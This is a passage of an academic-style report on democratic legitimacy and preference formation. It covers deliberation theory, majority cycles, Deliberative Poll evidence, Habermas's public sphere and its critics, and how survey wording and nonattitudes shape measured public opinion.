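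Elster, simplifying the theory of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, gives two reasons why public discussion might improve preferences. First, speakers in a public debate have to appeal to the common good, at least for show, because they cannot defend a policy just by saying that it benefits them. Second, people who keep talking about the common good eventually start to care about it. Elster is wary of the second reason because people may change their minds only to escape the discomfort of saying things they do not believe. He would not call preferences formed that way autonomous.

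The philosopher Joshua Cohen set out what good discussion would require in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). In his ideal procedure, participants are free, meaning that no prior authority binds them to a conclusion. They give reasons for their proposals, and only those reasons decide the outcome. They are equal under the rules and in practice, so wealth and power do not affect anyone's chance to contribute. They aim for an agreement that all can accept for good reasons, and vote if they cannot reach one. Cohen holds that a decision is legitimate only if equals could freely agree to it on the basis of reasons.

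The Hungarian government's campaign on Ukraine did badly by these standards, above all on equality. But no real debate meets all of Cohen's conditions, and coming closer to them is not always an improvement. Elster warns that a little discussion can be worse than none if it leads only some people to put the common good first. If one group gives up its special demands while another keeps pressing its own, the second group may get more.

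### Manin's answer to the circle

In *On Legitimacy and Political Deliberation* (1985, English translation 1987), the French political theorist Bernard Manin argued that legitimacy comes from the process by which people form their will. Many theorists had assumed that citizens already have a will, and that a decision is legitimate if it matches that will.

Manin's approach matters for the circularity problem because it removes the need to find *b*, the opinion people would hold without their rulers' influence. If Hungarians had no strong view on Ukrainian membership before 2022, Manin would still consider their decision legitimate, provided they heard the case for and against membership before making up their minds. His approach also gives the complaint about tainted origin a more usable standard. People should have had to consider the arguments against their opinion, even if outside influence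 helped shape it.

Discussion need not lead to agreement. Niesen (2025) explains in *La délibération politique, by Bernard Manin* that Manin thought debate gives people the material they need to convince themselves, and leads them to the choice they would have wanted to make earlier if they had known the evidence against their view.

But if a good process makes an opinion legitimate, as Manin proposes, whoever controls the process has power over what counts as legitimate. A minister could hold long public hearings and choose all the witnesses. Manin later argued, in *Political Deliberation & the Adversarial Principle* (2017), that free speech and varied participants are not enough to ensure that opposing arguments are heard together, and that somebody should actively arrange it. His model was ancient Athens, where orators attacked each other's proposals before an audience that then voted.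 If nobody opposes a proposal, someone should be given the job of finding its faults. This would be useful when all the main parties agree, which is where Ingham's reliance on competition looked weakest.

Manin was less successful in explaining why the majority should then decide. In 1987 he held that a majority's approval reflects the greater strength of its arguments. Niesen points out that "strength" means only success in persuading people, and asks how that could confer legitimacy if Manin doesn't claim that the arguments are right. A skilled propagandist can also persuade people. By the end of his life, Manin no longer thought that deliberation by itself requires majority rule.

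### A cycle that discussion can remove

Discussion may also help with a problem in voting itself. Suppose a town must choose between no flood wall (A), a low wall (B) and a high wall (C), and its voters fall into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: no wall | B: low wall | C: high wall |
| 2 | B: low wall | C: high wall | A: no wall |
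| 3 | C: high wall | A: no wall | B: low wall |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer no wall to a low one. Groups 1 and 2 prefer a low wall to a high one. Groups 2 and 3 prefer a high wall to none. Each option therefore loses to another by two groups to one, a pattern called a *majority cycle*.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the town first votes between no wall and a low wall, no wall wins and then loses to the high wall. If it starts with low against high, the low wall wins and then loses to no wall. If it starts with high against no wall, the high wall wins and then loses to the low wall. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing which two options the town votes on first, without changing anybody's mind.

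Now suppose Group 3 ranks the low wall last because it thinks the wall would be useless, and an engineer explains that it would stop most floods. Group 3 still wants the high wall most but now ranks the options C, B, A. The low wall beats no wall with the votes of Groups 2 and 3, and beats the high wall with the votes of Groups 1 and 2, so it wins whatever the order of voting.

The options now lie on one line, from no wall to a high wall, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that they rule out majority cycles and that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's first choice wins. Voters with such preferences also have no reason to misreport them under majority voting.

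Nobody in the town changed their first choice. Group 3 changed its belief about low walls but kept its aims. Landwehr argues that even rational choice theory, which treats people's basic aims as fixed, implies that their preferences between policies will change as they learn. The aggregative and transformative views therefore disagree less about cases like this than about changes in people's basic aims.

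### A test in thirteen cases

Real discussions may not work so neatly. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using nine Deliberative Polls. In each poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefing material, spend a weekend discussing the subject and questioning experts, and then answer the same questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues, such as electricity supply in Texas and the future of the British monarchy.

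The researchers measured *proximity to single-peakedness*, the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit one left-to-right order of the options. In the flood-wall example, it rises from 2/3 to 1. Across the 13 issues it rose by 0.101 on average, but not on issues that had already received a lot of public attention:

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average before | Average change |
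|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | +0.116 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | −0.006 |

The high-attention issues had only three options each, which automatically makes the measure higher and leaves less room for a rise, but the pattern remained after adjusting for this. The increase was also larger among people who did well on factual questions afterwards (0.147) than among the rest (0.052), which suggests that participants were not just copying rankings from politicians. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half first discussed sharing tax revenue between towns. On revenue sharing, the increase came largely or entirely while each half was discussing it, so the discussion itself probably caused the increase.

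People did not generally come to agree on what to do. In a poll for SWEPCO, a Texas electricity company, 103 of the 149 people with a recorded first preference chose wind or solar power before the discussion. Afterwards, conservation led with 115 of 224, followed by wind or solar with 65. First choices had become more divided, but proximity to single-peakedness rose from 0.405 to 0.556, meaning that participants saw the relation between the options more similarly.

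List and colleagues take these results to show that discussion can protect against cycles. The evidence is indirect, because on every issue one option could already beat or tie with each of the others before the discussion, so there was no cycle among the leading options to remove. Discussion changed which option this was on eight of the 13 issues. It therefore considerably affected what the majority wanted, so it matters a great deal who organizes it.

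Discussion may also create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found this tendency in computer simulations when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### Beliefs that serve the powerful

The cycle over the flood wall would have disappeared even if the engineer had been wrong, or had worked for a company that builds low walls. Single-peaked preferences can rest on false beliefs, and some people may profit from those beliefs.

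The political scientist Adam Przeworski made this a general objection in *Deliberation and Ideological Domination* (1998). He argued that political discussion is mostly about what policies will do, and much less about what people ultimately want. Citizens can rarely test claims about what policies will do, and people with more money can spread their claims more widely. Workers who want higher pay, for example, may accept a wage freeze because they have come to believe it is the only way to keep their jobs. In *Pathologies of Deliberation* (1998), Susan Stokes added that organized interests can also mislead politicians about what the public thinks.

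These beliefs can spread without anybody lying. Elster notes that there are usually several ways to serve the common good, each of which also benefits some group in particular. The group that would gain most from one of these ways is likely to favour an economic theory on which no other way would work. His example is the theories behind Ronald Reagan's early economic policy, whose supporters he does not accuse of insincerity. If he is right, making people argue in terms of the common good does not remove their self-interest, because their self-interest has already influenced what they think the common good is.

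Defenders of discussion can reply that counting preferences does nothing about such beliefs either. Someone who accepts a wage freeze because of a bad theory will vote for it even without discussion, and discussion at least gives opponents a chance to attack the theory. Chong and Druckman's experiments, in which strong opposing frames tended to offset each other, give this reply some support. But the reply holds only if people hear a competent opponent, so it is stronger for a forum that arranges for opposition, as Manin proposed, than for ordinary public debate, where the side with more money may do most of the talking.

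### Unequal authority in discussion

People taking part in a discussion may also have unequal influence. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that discussion tends to favour those who already have authority. She cited research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status talked more and were more likely to become foreman. Giving everyone a turn to speak doesn't solve this if listeners take the same argument less seriously from a cleaner than from a lawyer. Sanders also worried that the demand for calm arguments about the common good would exclude people with grievances. She suggested giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to show that everyone shares it.

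Moderators trained to stop anyone from dominating and a secret ballot at the end should both help. In Manin's Athenian model most people only listen, so they do not need to be confident speakers. Niesen thinks this kind of debate can partly offset social power. But the audience may still trust the more prestigious orator, and somebody has to choose the orators.

Many people will not take part in the discussion. Elster expects privileged people to be overrepresented in a demanding process, and some participants to join because they want power. Choosing participants at random, as the Deliberative Polls did, reduces this problem, but those chosen can still decline to attend.

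### Paternalism and the design of the forum

If politics should improve people's preferences, someone has to judge that they need improving. That can sound insulting, and dangerous if the government makes that judgment. The usual reply is that discussion, unlike censorship, leaves people free to reject every argument they hear. Sunstein adds that governments influence preferences through their laws anyway, so they cannot avoid the objection by doing nothing. This shows that neutrality is hard to achieve, but it is no reason to trust a government that influences preferences on purpose.

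Improving citizens also seems to work badly as an official aim. Elster argues that people benefit from political activity mainly when they are trying to achieve something else, much as a chess player enjoys the game only if he is trying to win. Citizens who meet to decide whether to build a wall may become better informed and more considerate in the process. If the town invited them to a meeting to become better citizens, with nothing to decide, they would have little reason to take it seriously.

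Even a forum with a real decision to make cannot authorize its own rules. Before anyone speaks, somebody has to choose the question, the options, the participants and the experts. If those choices need approval by discussion, that discussion needs rules too, and so on without end. This resembles Rousseau's problem of how a people could make good laws before good laws had shaped them.

One reply, suggested by Rousseau's own solution, is that the designer of the forum should gain nothing from its result. Six of the nine Deliberative Polls did not meet this condition, because the Texas electricity companies that commissioned them had an interest in the answers. Balanced briefings, competing experts and neutral moderators limited what a sponsor could do during the weekend, but they offer less protection against a sponsor who influences the list of options, since participants cannot rank a policy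 that is not on it.

Another reply is that the first rules do not need a perfect origin if people can challenge and change them later. The political theorist Cristina Lafont, in a passage quoted by Jane Mansbridge, describes democratic control as a continuing loop between public opinion and political decisions. On her account, governments should respond to considered opinion as it develops over time, rather than to what people happen to think at one moment. That would let people correct a badly designed forum, provided that those who benefit from the design cannot block the correction.

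The political theorist Marit Böker doubts that officially organized forums meet this condition. She argues that deliberative legitimacy requires citizens to demand justifications from their government, and that small citizen forums can instead serve the authorities. A government can commission such a forum, accept the recommendations it likes, ignore the rest, and then cite the public's considered judgement to support what it already wanted to do.

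## Habermas on the public sphere and undistorted communication

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) was more interested in unorganized discussion among citizens, associations and the press than in official forums. He called the setting for this discussion the *public sphere*. *Habermas's Case for Democracy*, a 2026 assessment, predicts that people will remember him above all for this idea, and treats his theory of communication as support for it.

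### From debate to display

In *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, Habermas (1962) describes how the public sphere rose and declined. Medieval kings and nobles displayed their rank before people who had no say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas*, readers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries met in coffee houses and salons to discuss novels, and later applied the same critical skills to public affairs. Rulers who had governed in secret now faced informed critics.

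From the 1830s, newspapers became businesses that sold advertising space. The press had passed on and amplified citizens' debates, but the mass media that grew out of it began to shape them. Companies then took up public relations, addressing people as citizens and hiding business aims behind a concern for the public welfare. Parties and governments copied the method. Habermas called the result *refeudalization*, because leaders were again displaying their prestige to an audience and seeking applause for decisions they had reached in private.

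Habermas's main example is the West German election of 1957. The governing parties tested their campaign measures beforehand. They showed the elderly chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, surrounded by his team, linked the opposition with Bolshevism, and got industrial leaders to delay price rises until after the vote. They also passed a pension reform that gave about six million retired people higher benefits and back payments. Habermas admitted that each measure's effect was hard to assess.

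The pensioners got real money, and Habermas accepted that campaign managers sometimes have to satisfy real needs because manipulation has limits. But surveys found that most people did not clearly understand how the new pensions worked, and the campaign never put the scheme up for debate. He concluded that the votes did not express a public opinion, since voters had not weighed the reform or exposed their views to criticism. Like Schumpeter, he thought even an undemocratic ruler could give people what they want, but he inferred from this that citizens must help form the opinion on which leaders act.

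The eighteenth-century public is a doubtful model, however. It consisted mostly of educated men with property, and Habermas thought their similar interests made reasonable agreement easier. They may therefore have agreed less because their arguments were good than because nobody with a reason to object was included.

### Agreement without deception or force

Habermas still needed a way to distinguish genuine agreement from managed agreement. In the 1970s he approached this problem by analyzing the welfare state. As *'Legitimation crisis' in the later work of Jürgen Habermas* summarizes the argument, governments that intervene to prevent economic crises move the trouble into culture, where it weakens the social support they rely on. They then need people to accept policies whose costs and benefits visibly result from political choices.

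In *Legitimation Crisis* (1973), Habermas proposed a way to judge whether people's acceptance of existing rules is genuine. He compared those rules with the ones people would have accepted after discussing them freely, knowing the limits their society faced. If the existing rules survive only because that discussion never took place, they may be suppressing an interest that everyone could share.

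In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that people already rely on something like this standard whenever they talk in order to reach an understanding. Suppose that after a chemical leak an environment minister tells the people of a town to go on drinking the tap water because it is safe. She makes three *validity claims*, which listeners can accept or challenge:

- **Truth:** the water is safe. Residents can ask for the measurements.
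- **Rightness:** she may properly ask this of them. They can ask why their town should bear the risk.
- **Sincerity:** she means what she says. They can ask whether she drinks the water herself.

The minister engages in *communicative action* if she wants an agreement that residents are free to refuse and is ready to defend all three claims. She engages in *strategic action* if she only wants them to comply. She can do that openly, by offering compensation, or secretly, by hiding a failed test. An open bargain can be fair, but accepting the money does not mean that residents agree the water is safe.

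Hiding the test is *manipulation*, because the minister knows she is deceiving people. In *systematically distorted communication*, the speakers also deceive themselves. Officials and residents may have relied on the chemical company's figures for so long that nobody thinks to ask for others. They can then talk sincerely and reach an agreement without noticing that the company has decided what counts as evidence. This resembles Lukes's third dimension of power and is similarly hard to detect.

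The minister need not give every reason at once. Residents may accept her word because they trust that she could give reasons if they asked. Habermas could therefore count voters as responding communicatively when they follow a legislator who states a position without giving reasons, as in Broockman and Butler's experiments, provided the legislator is able and willing to defend it.

On this account, an agreement has authority only if people could have reached it in a discussion open to everyone affected, where all had an equal chance to speak and nobody was deceived or coerced. These conditions are close to Cohen's ideal procedure. Like Manin's standard, they allow some influence. The minister's word may be residents' only reason for believing that the water is safe, but the belief is sound enough if they would still hold it after asking their questions.

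### From a complaint to a statute

Millions of people cannot hold a discussion under these conditions. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas therefore divided deliberation between two tracks connected by elections. On the informal track, citizens, associations and the media raise problems and form competing opinions, but decide nothing. On the formal track, parliaments, governments and courts make binding decisions under rules that require them to consider reasons.

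Suppose the town's residents want a legal limit on the chemical in drinking water. The table follows their demand and shows how powerful people could reverse the flow at each step.

| Step | How the demand should travel | How power can reverse the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society | Residents compare illnesses, pay for tests and form an association | The company funds a rival residents' group |
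| Media | Journalists check the tests and report the arguments | The ministry's press office supplies both the story and the experts |
| Elections | Parties take positions and voters choose between them | Party leaders agree to keep the issue out of the campaign |
| Parliament | Committees question witnesses and members vote on a bill | Members approve a deal that ministers and industry made in private |
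| Administration and courts | An agency enforces the limit and courts hear complaints | The agency lets the company write the technical rules |
| Public reaction | Residents see the new test results and judge the government | The government advertises its success and leaves out the bad results |

Habermas did not think most laws begin with residents. He also described laws that officials and organized interests settle without involving the public, and policies that a government adopts and then campaigns for, drawing on American research into how issues reach the political agenda. Orbán's vote on Ukraine is an example of the second. But Habermas pointed out that activists and intellectuals outside government had first raised issues such as nuclear energy and environmental damage. He thought citizens could reverse the usual flow of issues from the centre when they perceived a crisis.

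A policy can start with the government and still be legitimate, since somebody has to draft proposals and ministers often know more, but people outside government must be able to stop or change it. Habermas (2022), in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public*, says that voters must be able to recognize a connection between their decisions and what the government does. He adds that a government does not meet the standard if it serves citizens' interests without carrying out a will they formed democratically, which this report calls congruence without responsiveness.

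### Law and opinion as mutual supports

The residents could not have pressed their demand without freedom of speech, freedom of association and the vote, all of which depend on law. The law gets its legitimacy from citizens who use those freedoms to form opinions and choose legislators. Habermas accepts this circle and holds that individual rights and popular sovereignty are "equally original": neither comes first, and each depends on the other. Citizens use their political rights to decide how to distribute private rights and welfare benefits, and those rights and benefits give them the security to use their political rights.

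The circle isn't benign just because law and public opinion support each other. Suppose a government passes a law that gives its friends control of television, and television then persuades the public to support the law. Habermas would reply that this law fails because it doesn't secure an equal freedom to object. That seems right, but then what matters is which rights the law secures, and the mutual support adds little. Somebody also has to decide what those rights are. If the majority decides, its opinion needs the protection of rights it has not yet defined, and if a philosopher decides, the people no longer make their own laws.

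The American legal theorist Frank Michelman raised the same difficulty about founding a constitution, since the first assembly cannot get its authority from democratic procedures that do not yet exist. Habermas answered in 2001 that a constitution is a project that later generations correct. Constitutions that declared equality while denying women the vote, for example, gave women a principle they could use to challenge their exclusion. Habermas still held this view in 2022, when he described basic rights as promising more than any society has yet delivered.

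This is a better answer to Rousseau's circle than his lawgiver. Like the loop that Lafont describes, it depends on people being able to win corrections, and a government can prevent those corrections by weakening the rights that protect its critics. A later correction also does not authorize what the government did to people in the meantime.

Habermas himself gives a case in which the loop does harm. Poor citizens who see no improvement in their lives stop voting, parties then neglect them because they expect no votes from them, and this gives them another reason not to vote. How much harm results depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose that turnout among poor voters is 70% and something lowers it by 10 points (the numbers are invented). If each lost point leads to neglect that costs another *k* points, the total loss is

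10 + 10k + 10k² + … = 10 / (1 − k)

Turnout falls by 20 points to 50% with k = 0.5, and by 50 points to 20% with k = 0.8. An initial gain would grow in the same way until it reached a ceiling, so mutual support between rights and participation can either strengthen or weaken a democracy.

### Fraser's many publics

In his early work, Habermas concentrated on one public and said little about the people it left out. In the preface to the 1962 book he acknowledged a "plebeian" public sphere of uneducated people, but set it aside as a variant that history had suppressed. In *Rethinking the Public Sphere* (1990), the American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that exclusion did more damage to the theory than his treatment of it suggests. Like Sanders, she doubted that people can ignore differences of status while they talk. She added that in a single public the dominant group's way of speaking tends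 to pass for neutral.

Nancy Fraser called the settings in which members of subordinated groups develop their own accounts of their identities, interests and needs *subaltern counterpublics* (*Nancy Fraser*, Critical Legal Thinking, 2016). American feminists, for example, had their own journals, bookshops and conferences, and spread terms such as "sexual harassment". Before that, a woman could be sexually harassed without having a word that made it a public issue. The example helps with the problem of grievances that never arise, because it shows how people can discover an interest that the main public gave them no way to express.

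Fraser also objected to keeping private interests out of discussion, since a dominant group can label a complaint "private" to avoid answering it. She distinguished *weak publics*, which only form opinions, from *strong publics* such as parliaments, which also make decisions. *Feminism, Capitalism, and Critique* (2017) treats her main points, including the attention to inequality and the replacement of one public with several, as established in work on deliberative democracy.

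Habermas accepted much of this. He conceded that the exclusion of women had helped to shape the bourgeois public sphere, and his two-track model describes a network of overlapping publics, with Fraser's weak publics on the informal track. But he wanted the network to remain open to everyone. Fraser, too, expected counterpublics to address a wider audience, and recognized that some were hostile to democracy and equality. A group whose members talk only to each other may free them from the government's influence but leave them dependent on its leaders.

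### Applying a test about what people would have said

Deborah Cook (2001), in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic*, notes that Habermas's proposal may seem "irredeemably idealistic", because only a much more democratic system would give all citizens a real chance to debate freely and at length. This makes the test hard to apply in practice, because a critic can only guess what people would accept after an undistorted discussion unless that discussion is held.

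Habermas replied in 2022 that he was not imposing a distant ideal, because citizens who vote already assume that their votes count equally and that the system is mostly honest, and they react when institutions openly disappoint them. He thought that the crowd that stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 would hardly have responded to Donald Trump as it did if political elites had not disappointed many citizens' legitimate expectations for decades. His argument may show that people hold this standard, but not that an observer can tell when a society meets it. Habermas said that the quality of deliberation is hard to measure even in parliaments and courts, and harder in a national debate.

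The test works better for finding faults than for certifying agreements. An observer can establish that a government hid evidence, threatened critics or excluded people without knowing what citizens would otherwise have thought. In Hungary's vote on Ukraine, the one-sided state campaign and the lack of an independent count are enough to undermine Orbán's claim to a mandate, but we cannot infer from them how Hungarians would have voted after a fair debate. In the first section's model, an observer can use the test to detect some of the influence in *s* but not to determine *b*.

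### Platforms without editors

Even this limited use of the test requires facts that people on different sides can check. Habermas feared that digital platforms were weakening that common ground. In his 2022 article, he says that they make every user a potential author but lack the editors who check and select material for newspapers. He observes that printing had made everyone a potential reader, but it took a long time before everyone could read.

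Habermas worried most about how platform users see the public sphere itself. People who mostly exchange views with those who agree with them may stop seeing the national debate as including everyone and start seeing it as just one more camp. Corrections then lose their force, because these users can no longer tell false news from true. He argued that platforms should be liable for what they spread, even though they do not write it, and called the maintenance of an inclusive public sphere "a constitutional imperative".

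The evidence for this is thin, and Habermas acknowledged that data to test his hypothesis about users' perceptions did not yet exist. The daily reach of printed newspapers and magazines in Germany fell from 60% in 2005 to 22% in 2020. But in an EU survey from late 2019, 77% of respondents named television as a main source of national political news, and only 20% named social media.

Others have questioned how much of the trouble comes from technology. *Political Deliberation vs. Social Media Branding in Crisis-Prone Capitalist Democracies* (Hofmann, 2023) emphasizes the economic side of Habermas's argument, in which crisis-prone capitalism lets political branding, which treats citizens as consumers, replace public debate. The communication scholar Kai Hafez shares much of Habermas's criticism of social media but doubts that the internet is an all-powerful "game changer". The 1957 election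 supports their caution, since a government with newspapers, radio and opinion surveys could already win approval for a reform that most voters did not understand.

In *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, Susen (2023) raises a different difficulty, that deliberative politics becomes harder to defend as viable when citizens share no religion or world view. Habermas thought agreement on constitutional principles could be enough, even if citizens disagreed fiercely about everything else. But citizens also have to reach that agreement somehow. By his own estimate, West Germans needed about half a century after the Nazi era to acquire a liberal political culture, and the state's schools and public broadcasters helped teach it to them.

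## How polls measure opinions that the survey itself can create

Governments routinely cite polls to show that the public agrees with them, but a poll is good evidence of agreement only if people held their opinions before the interviewer called. Some respondents had no opinion until then, and their answers are directly endogenous because the questionnaire helped to produce the opinions it was meant to record.

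### Answers without opinions

A *nonattitude* is a survey answer given by someone who held no opinion before being asked. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that such answers are common. He used interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Overall public opinion hardly changed, and people's 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their 1958 answers should have been the better predictor.

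Converse proposed that some people had real and stable opinions while the rest chose at random. If *c* is the share with a real opinion, those people always repeat their answer, and half of the others repeat it by luck:

share on the same side twice = c + (1 − c)/2

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives c = 0.30, so 70% of people would be guessing. The model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about whether government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. It fitted the answers to the other questions less well, probably because some people had changed their minds for a reason.

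If this many people guessed, whoever wrote the question could greatly influence the result. If the 30% with opinions favour a policy by four to one and the guessers split evenly, a poll would show 59% in favour. If the wording instead leads 70% of the guessers to say no, support drops to 45%, and the public appears to oppose a policy that is very popular among people who have thought about it.

Several researchers rejected Converse's conclusion. Among them, Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that most people have stable attitudes and that vague questions make their answers fluctuate. In *Nonattitudes* (1981), Smith reviewed the dispute and found good evidence that many answers come from people who have no opinion, but he doubted that anyone could sharply separate people with attitudes from those without.

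Some of that evidence comes from questions about fictitious or very obscure legislation. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", which they had invented. Smith reports that a third of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on it. In a national survey on two real but very obscure bills, between 26% and 31% gave an opinion.

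These people often had reasons for their answers. Many who were asked about the Monetary Control Act apparently supported it because they assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, when it actually dealt with bank regulation. They did want lower inflation, but because of the bill's name they connected that wish to the wrong policy.

Party cues can also create opinions. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated Bishop's question about the non-existent Public Affairs Act 1975 online with an "unsure" option, and 15% gave an opinion. When the question said that Barack Obama wanted to repeal the act, 39% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats disagreed. When it said that Republicans in Congress wanted to repeal it, 28% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans disagreed. Jones's *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* reports that 18% of respondents in Britain took a position on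 the same act, splitting evenly. *Fictitious issues revisited* (2010) found that Britons who said they were interested in politics were more likely than others to evaluate policies that did not exist.

### A sample of what comes to mind

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) offers an explanation of survey answers that doesn't assume people guess at random or have fixed attitudes. It fills in the last step of Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, in which people answer from the ideas that come to mind most easily. Zaller and Feldman define a *consideration* as a reason for favouring one side of an issue. They assume that most people hold conflicting considerations on most issues and average the ones they recall. Recall is partly random, but people are more likely to recall considerations they have thought about recently.

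In two interviews a month apart, a teacher gave opposite answers about government spending, each for reasons the teacher really held. In the first, the teacher strongly favoured more spending because schools were in crisis. In the second, the teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

Survey answers can be unstable even when nothing in a person's mind has changed. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about a policy, six for it and four against, and answers based on whichever comes to mind first. She says yes 60% of the time, so the chance that she gives the same answer in two interviews is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. In the surveys that Zaller and Feldman examined, 45% to 55% of people gave the same answer six months apart, and about 30% could have done so by chance.

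If her favourable considerations become twice as likely to come to mind, she says yes 75% of the time. A month of news coverage could have this effect, and so could the previous question in the survey. In one Cold War survey, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

To check whether people are as ambivalent as the theory requires, Zaller and Feldman asked some respondents afterward what had gone through their minds as they answered, and asked others to discuss the issue before answering. On three welfare and spending issues, 36% to 48% of those asked afterward showed some ambivalence, compared with about 75% of those who discussed the issue first. Those asked afterward had just committed themselves to an answer, so they probably mentioned mainly their reasons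 for it.

On this account, a poll's total can still be informative when many of the individual answers are not. If 55% approve of a president, the considerations in people's minds favour him on balance, even if a somewhat different 55% would say so next week. But that balance depends on what people have been hearing, which is how priming can change a poll's result.

### Whether a poll finds public opinion at all

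Other critics accepted that people could have opinions but denied that counting them reveals public opinion. In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the American sociologist Herbert Blumer complained that pollsters never say what public opinion is, and so cannot ask whether their method suits it. In his view, public opinion forms as groups with unequal influence press their views on people who make decisions. A trade union leader and a hermit may hold the same view, but a minister has to take account only of the union leader. Blumer accepted that polls suit elections, in which people act separately and each vote counts the same.

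According to *Opinion Research and Publicness*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu similarly complained that polling treats the public as an aggregation of individuals. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), Bourdieu rejected three assumptions that he found in every poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions should be asked. He noted that French pollsters had asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and 1968, and more than 200 after the student revolt of May 1968. Education had become a problem for the government, and pollsters then asked the public to treat that problem as its own. He added that politicians now claim to have public opinion on their side, as they once claimed to have God.

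I think the complaint about who chooses the questions is stronger than the complaint about equal counting. Sidney Verba, an American political scientist, argued in 1996 that surveys are valuable because they count everyone equally. Rich and educated people write more letters to politicians and give more money, so a minister who listened only to organized groups would hear less from the poor. But no respondent, rich or poor, can use a poll to raise an issue its sponsor left out.

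Published polls can also change the opinions they report. Until 2005, some French overseas territories voted after mainland exit polls had revealed who would win. Rebecca Morton and colleagues (2015) used the end of this arrangement to estimate that knowing the exit polls lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to back the expected winner. David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra (2014) found that Americans became somewhat more favourable to a policy when told that more of the public supported it. Some of this response to polls is sensible, since a voter may want to know that her favourite has no chance. But a sponsor who gets a majority by slanting a question may gain some real supporters by publishing the result.

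### What better questionnaires can remove

Pollsters have remedies for many of these problems, though each deals with a different influence.

A *split-ballot test* shows whether a question's wording affects the answers. The pollster randomly splits the sample in half and gives each half a different version of the question, so any difference beyond chance comes from the wording. In an American test from 1940, 62% said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. Such a test does not show which version is right.

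*Randomized order* keeps the sequence of questions or answers from favouring one side in the total, but the sequence still influences each person. If half the sample in the Cold War survey had heard each order, the combined result would have been 55%, which matches the result in neither half. Zaller and Feldman regard this remedy as a patch on a mistaken theory.

A "no opinion" filter reduces the pressure to invent an answer. In one of Bishop's experiments, letting people say they hadn't thought much about the issue cut the share who gave an opinion on the fictitious act from 24% to 4%, HuffPost reports. But filters also remove people who have thought about an issue and are torn. Smith estimates that they make up a third to a half of those who decline to take a side. The political scientist Adam Berinsky (2004) found another problem on welfare policy, where the people who give no opinion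 tend to be those with the most reason to support welfare.

*Measures of firmness* keep a passing reaction from counting as much as a settled view. In the early 1980s the pollster Daniel Yankelovich developed a "mushiness index", which asked people how much an issue affected them, how well informed they felt, how often they discussed it, and how likely they were to change their minds. A *repeated panel* reduces the effect of the mood of the day by interviewing the same people several times. The woman with ten considerations has a 68% chance of saying yes in most of five interviews, compared with a 60% chance of saying yes in a single interview. The gain is modest, and repeated interviews may lead people to follow the issue.

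Online polls now face a cruder problem, which is that a respondent may not be a person. In 2025, Sean Westwood showed that an AI program could complete surveys while passing 99.8% of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents.

All these remedies address only what happens during the interview. In the first section's model, even a flawless poll could only report *o*, the public's actual opinion. In the bottom row of that section's table, it would report 0.64, although the public would have wanted 0 without its rulers' influence. Some remedies could also make a successful campaign look better. People whom the government has persuaded over several years may hold firm opinions that stay the same however a question is worded. The filter would then keep them in the poll and remove people the campaign had failed to reach.

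### Estimating what informed people would think

Another approach tries to correct opinions for ignorance. Scott Althaus, in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), used surveys that tested people's political knowledge to estimate what the public would want if everyone were as knowledgeable as the best-informed respondents. In a simplified form, the method estimates this equation:

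support = α + βK + γD + δ(K × D)

Here *K* is knowledge on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is a demographic characteristic, such as being poor (1) or not (0). Real estimates include many such characteristics and usually use a model that keeps each prediction between 0 and 1. The last term, the interaction, lets knowledge shift opinion in different directions for different groups. The researcher then sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves *D* as it is, and averages the predictions.

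Suppose that the estimates for an inheritance tax are

support = 0.40 − 0.10K + 0.05D + 0.40(K × D)

and that poorer people make up 60% of the public (again, the numbers are invented).

| Group | Average knowledge | Support now | Support if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer (60%) | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Richer (40%) | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Knowledge makes poorer people favour the tax more and richer people favour it slightly less, turning minority support into a majority. In the surveys Althaus used, simulated opinion was more liberal than actual opinion on issues such as abortion, but more conservative on the size of government.

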